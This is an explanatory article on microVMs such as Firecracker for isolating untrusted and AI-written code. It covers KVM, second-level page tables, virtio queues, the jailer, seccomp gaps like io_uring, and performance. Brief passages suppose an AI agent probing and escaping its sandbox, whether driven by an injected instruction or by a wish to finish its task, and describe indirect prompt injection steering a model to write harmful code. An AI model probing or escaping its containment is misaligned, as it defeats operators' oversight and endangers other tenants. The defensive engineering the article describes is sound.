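# Lightweight virtual machines for isolating untrusted code

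## Untrusted code, shared kernels and virtual machines

A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, is a simulated computer that starts in a fraction of a second, uses a few megabytes of extra memory, and gives the program inside it a separate operating system. Cloud companies use microVMs to run code they have no reason to trust. For example, a service might run small programs submitted over the internet. One program may come from a stranger, and another from a user who had a language model write it and has not read it. To keep costs down, the service runs both on the same physical machine, alongside programs from hundreds of other customers, or *tenants*. It has to stop each program from reading another tenant's data or taking over the machine, without knowing in advance what any of the programs will do.

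The difficulty lies mostly in the *kernel*, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, devices and running programs. The processor runs kernel code at a privileged level, where it may touch any memory and any device. An ordinary program runs as a *process*, with its own private memory, at a level where the processor blocks such unrestricted access. A process that wants to open a file or send data over the network must therefore ask the kernel, through a *system call*. The processor switches to the privileged level, kernel code checks the request and carries it out, and control returns to the process. *My VM is Lighter (and Safer) than your Container* (Manco et al., 2017) counts about 400 system calls in Linux. Many of them take several parameters, and the number of calls keeps growing.

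A flaw in the code behind any of those calls may let a process make the kernel perform an operation on its behalf that should have been refused. For an ordinary Linux process, the system calls make up most of the *attack surface*, which is the set of interfaces through which untrusted code can send input to more privileged code. The entire kernel belongs to the *trusted computing base*, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold.

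### Containers, language runtimes and virtual machines

A *container* is a group of processes that Linux isolates from other processes, though they all share the same kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) described their microVM software, explains the mechanisms involved. Namespaces give the group its own view of process numbers, user accounts and network interfaces. Control groups, or cgroups, cap its share of processor time and memory. A *seccomp filter* limits which system calls its processes may make, and with which arguments. The paper ranks the filter as the most important of these for security, which makes sense because the filter determines how much kernel code a hostile process can reach.

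Filtering system calls is difficult because programs depend on them. A trivial Linux program uses 15, while a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04, a popular version of Linux, needs 224 to run without problems, plus 52 kinds of ioctl, a catch-all device request. Blocking a call breaks any customer code that depends on it, but allowing it exposes the shared kernel code behind it. Agache and colleagues cite earlier research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, so blocking rarely used calls removes a disproportionate share of the risk. This helps a provider who knows what customers will run much more than one who has promised to run anything.

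Language runtimes avoid the problem by never giving the program direct access to the kernel. V8, Google's JavaScript engine for the Chrome browser, can hold many *isolates* in one process, each with its own program and its own region of memory, and V8 itself keeps them apart. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs customers' code this way. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, the company must fit thousands of tenants on a machine at no more than a couple of megabytes each, and giving every tenant a separate process could easily multiply processor use by ten.

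In exchange, tenants can't run whatever they like. Cloudflare accepts JavaScript and WebAssembly, a portable format that compilers can translate other languages into, but not native machine code. It also concedes that V8 has a wider attack surface than a virtual machine because it is extraordinarily complicated. To compensate, Cloudflare puts a second sandbox of namespaces and seccomp rules around the whole process, and it usually gets V8's security fixes into production within 24 hours. AWS ruled out language runtimes because customers of its Lambda service may upload any Linux program, and a significant portion do.

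The language restriction matters less for code that an AI system writes on the spot, since the system can write in whatever language the sandbox accepts. Cloudflare now sells isolates for this purpose. According to its *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, their only drawback compared with containers is that the code must be in JavaScript. This slightly understates their limits. In the talk *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code*, Agrawal (2026), who works at Cloudflare, turns to fuller Linux sandboxes for work that needs files, installed packages and a development server running in the background.

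A *virtual machine* adds a second kernel. The physical machine and its operating system are the *host*, and the virtual machine is the *guest*. The guest kernel handles all of the untrusted program's system calls without filtering them. The host treats the guest kernel as hostile too. A program that breaks into the guest kernel controls only a virtual machine that no other tenant uses. To harm another tenant, it still needs a *VM escape*, which is access to the host beyond what the virtual machine was meant to allow. On Linux, a part of the host kernel named KVM runs the guest using special processor features. An ordinary host program, the *virtual machine monitor* (VMM), sets up the guest and supplies its virtual disk and network card.

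All this takes time and memory. Manco and colleagues timed each option on one server. A virtual machine with a minimal installation of Debian, another version of Linux, took half a second to create and another 1.5 seconds to boot. A container started in about 200 milliseconds and a bare process in 3.5 milliseconds. Most Linux guests also used hundreds of megabytes of memory or more, while a container used a few megabytes or tens of megabytes. Some customers' functions on Lambda use only 128 megabytes, so adding a 128-megabyte operating system to each would halve the number that fit on a server.

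Agache and colleagues write of this dilemma, "We built Firecracker because we didn't want to choose." It had already caused problems for AWS. When AWS launched Lambda in 2014, it used containers to separate each customer's functions and ordinary virtual machines to separate customers from each other. The containers still forced a choice between security and compatibility, and AWS struggled to pack changing workloads efficiently into virtual machines of fixed size. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), written by a co-author of the paper, adds that customers were asking for faster scaling and lower latency, which AWS knew it could not build on traditional virtual machines.

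### What the untrusted program might be trying to do

The strength of the barrier needed depends on the code it contains. The mildest case is code that is buggy but not malicious, which might delete the wrong directory or print a password into a log. Agrawal lists hallucinations (things a model makes up and presents as fact) and accidental exposure of credentials among the risks of AI-written code. Almost any of the barriers above will contain a program that is not designed to escape. Such a program is more likely to harm its neighbors by exhausting shared resources. Manco and colleagues point out that a container that uses up the machine's memory, or keeps starting processes without limit, can deny service to every other container on the host.

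A hostile tenant is a person who rents space on a machine in order to break out of it. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* makes this the default assumption, treating customer workloads as both "sacred" and "malicious", so the provider must not touch them and must also defend against them. Such an attacker is in a strong position because anyone attacking a hosting service has a full programming language to work with, already running on the victim's machine, as Corry and Gupta observe in *Safe in the sandbox*, an account of Cloudflare's defenses. The attacker may also be someone other than the customer. Agrawal's list also includes indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document that a model will read, and the model then writes harmful code for a user who didn't ask for it.

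The third case is an AI agent that can look for flaws itself. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. If it is good enough at security research, it could find a way out of the guest even when no customer is malicious. It might probe the boundary because of an injected instruction, or because the boundary prevents it from finishing its task. It can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing, in as many copies as the operator starts. AWS had hundreds of thousands of Lambda customers by 2020, and running their code is real experience with bugs and human attackers, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the boundary would contain such an agent.

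### Where microVMs came from

Several groups tried in the mid-2010s to make virtual machines as light as containers. Intel launched Clear Containers in 2015, according to Intel (2017), and ran each container as a small virtual machine. Its engineers reported start times under 150 milliseconds and 18 to 20 megabytes of extra memory per container. In October 2017, Manco and colleagues, most of them at NEC Laboratories Europe, followed with LightVM, which tested whether the tradeoff between isolation and speed was real. They worked with Xen, a hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines) that sits directly on the hardware. They found that much of the delay came from bloated guests and slow management software, so they rewrote the management software and shrank the guest to a *unikernel*, a single application linked to just enough operating system code to run it. The result booted in 2.3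 milliseconds, so virtualization itself was evidently not what made virtual machines slow. However, a unikernel cannot run arbitrary Linux programs, and AWS rejected the approach for that reason.

In December 2017, the OpenStack Foundation announced Kata Containers, a merger of Intel's Clear Containers with runV, a similar system from the company Hyper (*Kata Containers Project Launches to Build Secure Container Infrastructure*, 2017). Kata came packaged with QEMU, a large general-purpose VMM.

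Google had meanwhile written a small VMM, Chromium's *crosvm*, to run Linux and Android guests on ChromeOS, its laptop operating system. It wrote crosvm in Rust, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors behind security flaws. Firecracker began as a copy of crosvm. Its developers explain in *Building the virtualization stack of the future with rust-vmm* that the two soon diverged because Google wanted to isolate applications on a laptop and AWS wanted to run many tenants' work on a server. AWS (2018) announced Firecracker on November 26, 2018, and released the code. Agache and colleagues report a start time of under 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of under 5 megabytes per guest, with each guest running a trimmed-down but otherwise ordinary Linux kernel.

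A month later, employees of Amazon, Google, Intel and Red Hat started rust-vmm, a shared library of parts for building such monitors. Firecracker's developers wanted it partly for security, because until then each project had to port and review the other's fixes separately. But a flaw in a shared part can affect every monitor that uses it.

### How much of the boundary is hardware

A microVM's isolation depends on software as well as hardware, though people often describe it as hardware-style isolation. Agache and colleagues write of a boundary "supported in hardware and comparatively simpler software". The processor stops a guest from reading memory that the host has not assigned to it. But when the guest writes to its disk, the processor can only pause it and hand control to the host. KVM, the VMM and the host kernel's storage code then handle the write, and a flaw in any of them could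 let the guest escape. None of this software is tiny. Agache and colleagues put KVM at 120,000 lines of code and QEMU at more than 1.4 million. Manco and colleagues preferred Xen partly because KVM, as part of Linux, brings a much larger trusted computing base.

Alternatives to virtual machines also use hardware for isolation. Containers depend on the processor to keep ordinary processes out of the kernel's memory. Corry and Gupta describe how Cloudflare tags each isolate's memory with one of about 12 hardware keys, chosen at random, so that an illegal read from one isolate into another triggers a processor fault about 11 times in 12. Virtual machines can also use container techniques. The virtual machine monitor crosvm can run each virtual device in a separate process confined by namespaces and a seccomp filter, which containers also use.

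IBM researchers Williams, Koller and Lum argue in *Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud* (2018) that virtual machines isolate well because the guest requests only simple operations from the host, such as sending a raw network packet, and that a program can use an equally simple interface without virtualization. They ran a small web server in four ways and counted the distinct host kernel functions each used to deliver one page. An ordinary process used 530. A virtual machine on QEMU and KVM used 443, more than 100 of which belonged to the virtualization code itself. A process that carried its own networking code, and so relied less on the kernel, used 353. QEMU without KVM, which imitates the processor entirely in software, used 268, but it handled less than a tenth as many requests per second as the ordinary process.

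The count is a rough measure, and Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of vulnerabilities expected in the code might be a better one. The count also covers only the functions a well-behaved server used, whereas a hostile program will look for everything it can reach. An ordinary process can make any system call its filter allows, so the comparison is fair only if someone can write a filter that limits each program to the functions it needs. AWS could not do that for Lambda because it does not know what customers will upload. With a virtual machine, the host can restrict the VMM, whose needs are known, without restricting the customer's program.

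## How the processor and KVM confine a guest

With KVM, guest code runs directly on the physical processor in *guest mode*. Most instructions behave normally in this mode, but the processor stops at any that would affect the rest of the machine. KVM switches the processor into guest mode and takes over whenever the processor leaves it.

Guest mode has its own privileged level, where the guest kernel runs, and its own unprivileged level, where the guest's programs run. An ordinary system call inside the guest therefore goes from the program to the guest kernel and back without involving the host.

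### The loop of a virtual CPU

A microVM runs as one process on the host. Each of its virtual CPUs is a *thread* in that process, a sequence of instructions that the host kernel schedules separately. According to Browserbase's *What is Firecracker*, a Firecracker process has two other kinds of thread, one that receives management commands and one that emulates the guest's devices.

A new virtual machine has no memory and no virtual CPUs, as the Linux kernel documentation explains in *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation*. The VMM adds both. It sets aside a stretch of its own memory and tells KVM at which addresses the guest should see it. This assignment is a *memory slot*. For each virtual CPU, the VMM and KVM also share a small block of memory in which KVM reports why the guest stopped. The virtual CPU's thread then repeats the following loop until the machine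 shuts down:

1. The thread makes a system call named KVM_RUN.
2. KVM loads the guest's saved state and switches the processor into guest mode. This is a *VM entry*.
3. Guest code runs at native speed until it does something the processor will not let it finish, or until the host needs the processor back. The processor then makes a *VM exit*: it leaves guest mode and continues at an address in KVM that KVM chose beforehand. The guest has no say in where host code resumes.
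4. KVM looks up the reason for the exit. If it can deal with the event itself, it does so and returns to step 2. If not, KVM_RUN returns to the VMM.
5. The VMM reads the reason from the shared block, carries out the operation and calls KVM_RUN again.

Suppose the guest kernel prints the letter A on its serial console, a simple text connection. It executes an instruction that sends one byte to port 1016, the traditional address of a PC's first serial port, and the processor exits. KVM doesn't provide a serial port, so KVM_RUN returns. The shared block now contains the port number, the direction of the transfer, its size and the location of the byte. Firecracker's serial port, which has around 250 lines of code according to Agache and colleagues, outputs the letter. The next KVM_RUN resumes the guest after the instruction.

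A guest running an endless loop cannot keep a processor core to itself. The host's timer interrupts the core at intervals, which forces an exit and lets the host kernel schedule something else. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues point out in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* that no host code runs on that core between exits. An attacker in the guest can therefore influence host code mainly through what happens at an exit, or through memory shared with the VMM. In the serial port example, the guest chose a port number and a byte, which leaves little to misinterpret, but network and disk requests are more complicated.

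### Two sets of page tables

A processor handles memory in *pages*, usually of 4,096 bytes. Programs use *virtual addresses*, and the processor translates each one into a physical address using *page tables*, which the kernel maintains. An ordinary kernel uses these tables to keep processes out of each other's memory.

A guest kernel maintains page tables too, but the addresses in them are *guest physical addresses*. KVM maintains another set, the *second-level page tables*, which map guest physical addresses to *host physical addresses*, the locations in the machine's real memory. Intel calls these extended page tables, and AMD calls them nested page tables.

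Take a guest with 128 megabytes of memory, or 32,768 pages numbered from 0. One of its programs reads virtual address 20,600, which is byte 120 of page 5:

| Kind of address | Page | Byte within page | Full address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest virtual | 5 | 120 | 20,600 |
| Guest physical | 300 | 120 | 1,228,920 |
| Host physical | 91,000 | 120 | 372,736,120 |

The guest's page table maps page 5 to page 300, and KVM's second-level table maps page 300 to page 91,000. The position within the page never changes. The processor does both lookups in hardware and remembers recent results, so most memory accesses skip both lookups.

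Suppose an attacker controls the guest kernel, and host page 91,001 contains another tenant's password. The attacker can write 91,001 into the guest's page table, but the processor treats every number in that table as a guest physical page, so it looks up page 91,001 in the second-level table. The guest's pages stop at 32,767, so the processor finds no entry and exits to KVM without reading anything. No other number would reach the password either, because the processor never treats a number from the guest's tables as a host physical address. The attacker also cannot add the missing entry, because the second-level tables do not give the guest access to the host memory that holds them.

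The processor enforces these tables, but KVM has to fill them in correctly. It usually adds entries on demand. When the guest first touches page 300, the entry is missing, so the processor exits to KVM. KVM uses the memory slot that covers the page to find the corresponding part of the VMM's memory. It then gets a real page from the host's memory manager, records it in the second-level table and resumes the guest. If no slot covers the address, KVM treats the access as a device request and passes it to the VMM.

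KVM also has to keep the tables correct afterwards. The Linux kernel documentation, in *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, lists the requirements for this code. Two of them are that a guest must not touch host memory that the host has not assigned to it, and that Linux must keep control of guest memory so that it can move pages or swap them out to disk. Each time Linux takes a page back, KVM must therefore find and remove every second-level entry that points to it. If KVM missed one, the processor would still let the guest access page 91,000 after Linux had given that page to another tenant.

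The protection also works in only one direction. Guest memory is part of the VMM's own memory, so the VMM can read and write all of it. The VMM relies on this access to move data in and out of the guest.

### The path of a network packet

When a program in the guest sends a web request, it makes a system call to the guest kernel. The kernel's network code adds headers and assembles an Ethernet frame, the unit of data that a network card sends. All of this happens in the guest. To get the frame to the host, Firecracker uses *virtio*, a standard interface through which a guest exchanges disk and network data with its host.

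Virtio works through queues in the guest's memory, which both the guest and the device can access. In the common layout, which the standards body OASIS sets out in *virtio v1.3*, each queue has three parts. The *descriptor table* holds a 16-byte descriptor for each buffer, with its guest physical address, its length, some flags and, if the data continues in another buffer, the number of the next descriptor. The guest writes to the *available ring* to list the buffers that are ready for the device, and the device writes to the *used ring* to list those it has finished with.

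Suppose the frame is 1,000 bytes long and starts at guest physical address 1,228,800. The guest's network driver writes that address and length into a free descriptor, say number 7. It puts a 7 in the available ring, advances the ring's counter, and notifies the device by writing to an address that no memory slot covers. That write makes the processor exit to KVM. The VMM can arrange in advance for KVM to signal its device thread and resume the guest immediately, without returning from KVM_RUN. The guest can then keep running while the device thread sends the frame.

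The device thread finds the 7, reads the descriptor, and checks that all 1,000 bytes lie within the guest's memory. It converts the guest physical address into an address in its own memory and writes the frame to a *TAP device*, a software network card that receives frames from a program instead of a cable (Linux kernel documentation, *Universal TUN/TAP device driver*, 2002). The host kernel's network code then handles the frame like any other incoming frame, applies its routing and firewall rules, and sends it out through the physical card. Meanwhile, the VMM puts the 7 in the used ring so that the guest can reuse the buffer.

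The hardware enforces some of the limits along this path, and software enforces others:

| Step | What enforces the limit | Guest-controlled data that host code interprets |
|---|---|---|
| The program calls the guest kernel | Processor and guest kernel | None |
| The guest kernel writes the frame and the descriptor | Processor, through second-level page tables | None |
| The driver notifies the device | Processor, by forcing an exit | The address and value of the write, in KVM |
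| The VMM reads the queue | VMM software | Counters, addresses, lengths, flags and links |
| The VMM writes the frame to the TAP device | Processor and host kernel | The frame and its length |
| The host forwards the frame | Host kernel software | Packet headers |

The hardware provides the least protection when the VMM reads the queue. Second-level page tables limit the addresses that guest code can use, but the VMM is a host process whose own page tables map both the guest's memory and the VMM's private data. If the VMM accepted a descriptor that pointed outside the guest's memory, it might send its private data out as a packet. Incoming packets are more dangerous because the VMM writes them into buffers the guest supplies, so a faulty check could let the guest choose where the VMM overwrites its own data.

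The virtio standard restricts what a driver may put in the queue. For example, a chain of descriptors must not loop or be longer than the queue. But a hostile guest kernel can ignore the standard, so the VMM has to check for violations. The guest can also change a descriptor while the VMM is reading it, since both have access to the same memory. A careful VMM therefore copies the descriptor first, then checks and uses only the copy.

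### Root access inside the guest

Flaws in the Linux kernel sometimes let an ordinary program gain the powers of *root*, the administrator account with full control of the system. In a microVM, such a flaw gives the program control of the guest kernel only. The attacker can then rewrite the guest's page tables, put invalid data in the virtio queues and send any value to any port. The checks above are designed to handle a guest kernel that does these things, so root access inside the guest does not by itself give access to the host.

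An ordinary program in the guest normally can't write descriptors or use device ports directly, so it has to break into the guest kernel before it can send malformed requests to the host. A service that gives customers root in their own guests removes this protection, so a provider shouldn't rely on it.

An attacker with root inside the guest can still harm the customer who owns it. AWS Lambda reuses each microVM for many successive calls to one function, and in 2020 it kept each microVM for up to 12 hours. An attacker who took over the guest during one call could read the data of later calls, which would belong to the same customer but might come from different users of that customer's website.

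### The components that must work correctly

The trusted computing base of a microVM leaves out the guest kernel but still includes a lot:

- The processor and its *microcode*, the updatable internal instructions that implement part of its behavior. They enforce guest mode and both sets of page tables. Flaws here include leaks through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed.
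- KVM, which handles every exit and writes the second-level page tables.
- The VMM, which interprets the virtio queues. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines in 2020, including automated tests and automatically generated code.
- The parts of the host kernel that manage memory, schedule threads, and handle network and disk traffic.
- Any program on the host that talks to software in the guest. On Lambda, a process called the MicroManager exchanges requests and responses with each microVM over a network connection. It serves many tenants, so Agache and colleagues single out its protocol as important for security.

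A flaw in the VMM is less serious than a similar flaw in KVM. An attacker who takes over the VMM controls one host process, which Firecracker's launcher, the *jailer*, has already confined. To go further, the attacker normally needs a second flaw, for example in the host kernel. KVM is part of the host kernel, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole machine despite the jailer. AWS removed more than a million lines from the VMM by replacing QEMU with Firecracker, but this did not shrink KVM or the rest of Linux.

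Agache and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Linux gives Firecracker a larger trusted computing base. They chose Linux anyway, partly because components such as schedulers can take decades to get right, and partly because AWS staff already knew how to run Linux systems. They also considered designs with much smaller hypervisors, but found none mature or portable enough.

They also argue that a VMM mostly uses popular parts of the kernel, which contain few of its bugs. This is somewhat reassuring, but popular code has mostly handled ordinary input. A hostile guest can send it strange input, such as a packet with headers that no normal program would produce.

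### Virtual machines inside virtual machines

KVM needs the processor's virtualization features, which may be unavailable on a rented server. Most cloud servers are virtual machines, and the cloud company's hypervisor controls which processor features they can use. Such a server can run microVMs only if that hypervisor supports *nested virtualization*, which means running one virtual machine inside another.

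Nesting adds a layer of translation. Suppose the microVM's page 300 is page 91,000 of the rented server, as before. That server is now a guest too, so its page 91,000 might be page 2,500,000 of the real machine. Together with the microVM's own page tables, this makes three translations, but the processor can do only two. When KVM is the outer hypervisor, it combines the last two into a single table, which maps page 300 straight to page 2,500,000. It has to update that table whenever either of the two mappings changes.

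Exits also become slower. An exit from the microVM goes first to the outer hypervisor, which may have to run the rented server's KVM to handle the event. That KVM may trigger further exits before the microVM can continue.

For years AWS did not offer nested virtualization on its ordinary servers. Anyone who wanted to run Firecracker there had to rent a *bare-metal* server, a whole physical machine with no hypervisor underneath. Lambda ran on these in 2020, but they are inconvenient for smaller companies. Even the cheapest were quite expensive, according to Akaike (2026), in *[Update] I tried nested virtualization which is now available on instances*. AWS also warns that one can take 20 minutes or more to become available, because the machine first checks all its hardware and firmware. A service that needs extra capacity quickly therefore has to keep some of these large machines idle.

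AWS added nested virtualization to its ordinary servers in February 2026, years after Google. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* (2026) quotes Anurag Goel, the head of the hosting company Render, who called it "a big deal" because companies could now run Firecracker without expensive bare-metal servers. The feature initially worked on three families of servers with recent Intel processors. AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* now lists more than a dozen families, and AWS charges nothing extra for the feature. AWS still advises customers to consider bare metal for work that is sensitive to performance or has strict limits on delay.

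With nesting, an attacker who escapes a microVM and takes over the rented server still has to get past AWS's hypervisor, which separates that server from those of other AWS customers. But a company that sells sandboxes may run hundreds of its customers' microVMs on one rented server, and AWS's hypervisor doesn't separate those microVMs from each other. AWS states that it protects the boundary between rented servers and that the customer must secure the hypervisor and virtual machines inside them.

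## What a minimal virtual machine monitor leaves out

The "micro" in microVM describes only the VMM. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* points out that a 10-gigabyte Ubuntu image booted under Firecracker still counts as a microVM. The processor and KVM confine a guest in the same way whether its VMM is Firecracker or QEMU, so a microVM has no special protection against flaws in either of them. Its security advantage is that its VMM contains less code that a hostile guest can send input to.

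### What Firecracker does without

AWS's engineers made Firecracker from a copy of crosvm, mostly by deleting code, and ended up with fewer than half as many lines as crosvm, according to Agache and colleagues. The gap between Firecracker's 50,000 lines in 2020 and QEMU's 1.4 million exaggerates the difference in attack surface, because any one guest reaches only a small part of QEMU's code. QEMU can emulate whole computers with many kinds of processor, as the hosting company Northflank notes.

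The list of devices is a better guide, because each device is host code that interprets input from the guest. QEMU could emulate more than 40 devices, while Firecracker had a network card, a disk, a serial console and part of a keyboard controller. Firecracker's virtio disk took about 1,400 lines of code and its keyboard controller fewer than 50. According to AWS, the guest uses the keyboard controller only to reset the machine, because the machine has no power management hardware.

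An ordinary PC starts by running firmware, traditionally called the *BIOS*, which prepares the hardware and loads a boot program from disk. The boot program then loads the kernel. Firecracker has no BIOS. It copies a Linux kernel straight into the guest's memory and starts the first virtual CPU at the kernel's first instruction. A BIOS relies on old PC hardware, which the VMM would have to emulate. The BIOS code itself would run inside the guest, so a flaw in it would not directly endanger the host. Because Firecracker has no BIOS, the operator has to supply a suitable kernel, and Firecracker cannot boot Windows without significant changes.

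AWS left USB, sound and graphics out of Firecracker because typical serverless programs do not use them. It also left out PCI, the system through which a PC's processor finds and communicates with its devices. Firecracker instead placed each virtio device at a fixed range of memory addresses and gave the guest kernel a list of these ranges at boot. Unlike QEMU, Firecracker has no code to emulate processor instructions, though KVM has its own instruction emulator.

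Firecracker also lacks *live migration*, which moves a running virtual machine to another server, for example so that the operator can repair the first one. To support it, the VMM would have to copy memory while the guest keeps changing it, then recreate the state of every device on the new server. Lambda can work without live migration because it replaces every microVM within 12 hours. When AWS needs to update a server's software, it shuts the server down and starts a new one.

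Security was the stated reason for choosing virtual disks over shared folders. With a shared folder, the guest requests that files be opened, renamed or deleted by name, and host code carries out each request on the host's own file system. That code must ensure that no path or link leads outside the folder. With a virtual disk, the guest kernel runs the file system itself. When a program opens a file, the guest kernel finds where the data is and requests, for example, eight 512-byte sectors starting at sector 204,800. The VMM checks that these sectors lie within the disk and reads 4,096 bytes from position 104,857,600 of the disk image, which is usually a single file on the host. The host never interprets a file name from the guest, so the guest cannot reach a large part of the host kernel's file system code.

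These omissions caused few compatibility problems for AWS. Agache and colleagues found no software that failed to run in a microVM, apart from software with specific hardware requirements.

### One process for each guest

Each microVM has its own Firecracker process. If a guest crashes its VMM or takes it over, the host kernel still isolates the other guests' VMMs, which run as separate processes. Having one process per microVM also simplifies management. An administrator can list the microVMs on a host with the standard Linux command for listing processes and shut one down by killing its process.

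Firecracker leaves scheduling microVMs across servers, packaging software and managing a fleet to other programs. These programs control each Firecracker process through a small *application programming interface* (API), using ordinary web requests sent over a Unix socket, a connection point that exists only on the host. In the simplest case, the operator specifies a kernel and one disk, then starts the machine. The operator can also choose which processor features the guest sees, so that servers with different processors look alike to it. With an API instead of command-line options, the operator can start and configure the process in advance and boot the guest only when a request arrives.

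The API also limits how fast a guest can use its disks and network card. Each limiter is a *token bucket*, which holds up to a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the device stops taking requests until more tokens arrive. Suppose a disk's bucket holds 100 tokens and refills at 1,000 a second. After an idle period, the guest can make 100 requests at once and then 1,000 a second, so it can make at most 10,100 in any ten seconds. In general, a bucket of size *B* that refills at rate *r* allows at most *B* + *rt* requests in *t* seconds. The operator can add a one-time burst to speed up booting. A separate bucket limits bytes instead of requests, and a network card has separate limits for sending and receiving.

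Firecracker leaves most resource limits to Linux cgroups, but AWS built its own limiters for disks and networks because each request uses processor time in both the VMM and the host kernel. A limiter inside the virtual device prevents that work from starting, and it doesn't depend on the guest's cooperation.

### What Rust prevents

QEMU and the Linux kernel are written mostly in C, which lets a program write past the end of a buffer or use memory it has already released. An attacker who triggers such an error may be able to take over the program. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could use released memory, and Rust programs check at run time that each index lies inside its buffer. In its 2018 announcement, AWS wrote that Rust "guarantees thread and memory safety".

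Rust's memory-safety guarantee covers only code that the compiler can check. A VMM shares memory with a guest that can change it at any moment, and the VMM also passes raw memory addresses to KVM. Rust allows such operations only in code marked *unsafe*, which programmers must check themselves. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reports an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker that might let a root user in the guest run code on the host.

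Rust also doesn't catch mistakes in a program's logic. A VMM could attach the wrong tenant's disk to a guest, or let a guest use up the host's memory, and still be memory-safe. The Firecracker 1.16 release notes, for example, describe a fix for a device that could allocate more host memory than the guest had provided.

### The jailer

The jailer limits the damage if a guest takes over the VMM. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a bulletin about a flaw in the jailer, calls it "a second line of defense". The jailer starts as root because setting up several of the restrictions requires it. It then switches to an ordinary user account and runs Firecracker.

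The table below lists the main steps in the same order as Firecracker's jailer documentation. The last column shows what each step takes away from an attacker who controls the VMM.

| Layer | What the jailer does | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private copy | Closes inherited files and copies the Firecracker program | Files the launching process had open, and memory shared with other Firecracker processes |
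| Resource limits and cgroups | Limits open files to 2,048 by default, and processor time and memory if the operator chooses | The ability to exhaust those resources |
| Chroot | Makes one directory the process's entire file system | The host's files and other tenants' disk images |
| Network namespace (optional) | Gives the process a separate set of network interfaces | Direct use of the host's interfaces and other guests' TAP devices |
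| Process namespace (optional) | Gives the process a separate list of processes | The ability to see or stop other processes |
| Dropped privileges | Switches to an ordinary user account | Operations that only root may perform |

*Chroot* is a Linux operation that changes which directory a process treats as the top of the file system. It does not reliably contain a process that has root, so the jailer also puts the process in its own *mount namespace*, a separate view of the attached file systems, and then detaches the host's file system from that view. The remaining directory contains the Firecracker program, the guest's own files, and the device files for TAP and KVM. Dropping root works best if each microVM has a different user account, because Linux gives processes with the same account considerable access to each other.

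The final layer is the seccomp filter. The version in the 2020 paper allowed 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 kinds of ioctl, of which KVM needed 22. QEMU can require up to 270 system calls. The jailer installed the filter at that time, but Firecracker now does so itself, according to its seccomp documentation. It uses separate filters for the main thread, the API thread and the virtual CPU threads. It installs those for the main and virtual CPU threads just before guest code runs, so calls needed only during startup don't have to stay available afterwards. Debug builds have no default filter, and an operator can also turn filtering off.

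The filter has grown to 55 allowed system calls in the version of Firecracker used by the sandbox company E2B, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov's *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026). That is still far fewer than the 361 they found that Docker's default container filter allows unconditionally. But the number of calls matters less than what an attacker can do with them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a way to reduce how much of the kernel a process can reach.

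Firecracker's seccomp filter allows *io_uring*, a Linux interface that lets a process place requests in a shared queue, but doesn't inspect those requests. *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026), from the security blog antiTree, argues that this makes the filter ineffective at containing an attacker who has taken over the VMM. The other layers of defense would still apply, and the post doesn't demonstrate an escape. Firecracker allows io_uring to support an optional disk feature that most users don't need, so blocking it by default looks like an easy improvement.

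An attacker who takes over the VMM can also send management commands to KVM, which the guest could not do. Firecracker has to send these commands, so the filter must allow them, and the attacker could exploit a flaw in how KVM handles them. The jailer is therefore better at keeping a hijacked VMM away from other tenants' files and processes than at protecting the host kernel.

### The cost in disk and network speed

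In a disk test on an AWS bare-metal server, Agache and colleagues had a Firecracker guest with two virtual CPUs read 4-kilobyte blocks at random, with 32 requests waiting at a time. The drive could handle more than 340,000 reads a second, but the guest reached about 13,000.

The main cause was that Firecracker handled disk requests one at a time. At 13,000 reads a second, each read takes about 77 microseconds. A drive with that delay can reach 340,000 reads a second only by working on about 26 at once. The difference would be much smaller for programs that wait for each read to finish before starting another. In a separate test with one request at a time, the slowest 1% of small reads took only about 49 microseconds longer than on the host. For large blocks, Firecracker more than doubled the delay. QEMU's disk code was better optimized, and with 128-kilobyte blocks it almost matched the physical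 drive.

Firecracker's write speeds in these tests were misleadingly high because the 2020 version did not implement *flush*, the disk command a guest uses to confirm that data has reached permanent storage. A power failure could therefore lose data that a database in the guest had recorded as safely stored. Firecracker has since added an optional mode that carries out flush requests.

Firecracker's network throughput reached about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 for the host through the same kind of TAP device. Cloud Hypervisor, a Rust VMM begun at Intel that shares much of Firecracker's code, reached 21 to 23, and QEMU reached 19 to 30, depending on the test. AWS attributed Cloud Hypervisor's lead over Firecracker to slightly better optimized virtio code, so some of the slowdown came from immature code rather than missing features. AWS considered Firecracker's speeds adequate for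 Lambda and reported no resulting problems in production.

Later versions are faster. In *We shipped Firecracker v1.7.0*, the hosting company Fly.io told customers to expect disk performance to improve by up to 10 to 15%, depending on their workload. Firecracker's *Changelog* lists a more efficient way for guests to manage network buffers, added in version 1.10. Firecracker's network performance documentation now gives a maximum of 25 gigabits a second on the same model of server, or 18 for very small packets. The guest in that test had eight virtual CPUs instead of two, which may account for some of the improvement. Virtualization adds about 0.06 milliseconds to packet latency in each direction.

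Firecracker's optional asynchronous engine, available since version 1.0, could speed up disk reads much more. It uses io_uring to give the drive many requests at once. Firecracker's *Block device IO engine* reports up to 30 times as many reads a second, roughly the size of the gap in the 2020 test. Writes improve by only 20 to 45%, and each one uses more processor time than it would without the engine.

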